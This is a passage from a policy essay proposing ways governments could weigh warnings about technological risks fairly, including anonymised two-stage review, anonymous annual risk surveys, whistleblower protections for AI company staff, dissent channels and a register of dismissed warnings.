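Officials can reduce contamination more easily than advocates can, because they decide how to read a warning. They could judge it in two stages. First, an aide removes the names and affiliations and sends the argument to technical reviewers, who rate how plausible it is and say what evidence would change their minds. The official then learns who wrote it and may change the rating, but has to write down why. The reason should concern the author's reliability, such as having faked data in 2019, rather than an association with people who believe in the singularity. Some reviewers will guess the source, and a warning that rests on private information can't be judged this way. No government seems to have tried two-stage review on warnings about new technologies.

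Officials could also routinely ask their advisers about disreputable risks. If a government asked every science adviser each year for anonymous probability estimates for 30 dangers, from pandemics to loss of control of AI, giving a number for AI would not mark anyone as a zealot. In Stephen Morris's model, an honest adviser has a reason to lie only because speaking up affects the adviser's reputation.

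Staff at AI companies need more protection than outside experts because their employers can punish them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only staff responsible for safety. An engineer like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify.

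Governments should protect their own dissenters too. Since 1971 American diplomats have had a "dissent channel" through which they can object to a policy in writing. Senior officials must reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. A science agency could set up a similar channel at little expense, but this wouldn't guarantee that officials believe the dissenters, and diplomats have often used theirs without changing anything.

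Finally, an agency could keep a register of every warning it decides not to pursue, with the reason and a date for reviewing the decision. After ten years it would know how many of its dismissals had been mistakes, and whether it had been harder on unpopular sources than their record deserved. At present nobody can say, because the warnings that came to nothing are mostly lost.
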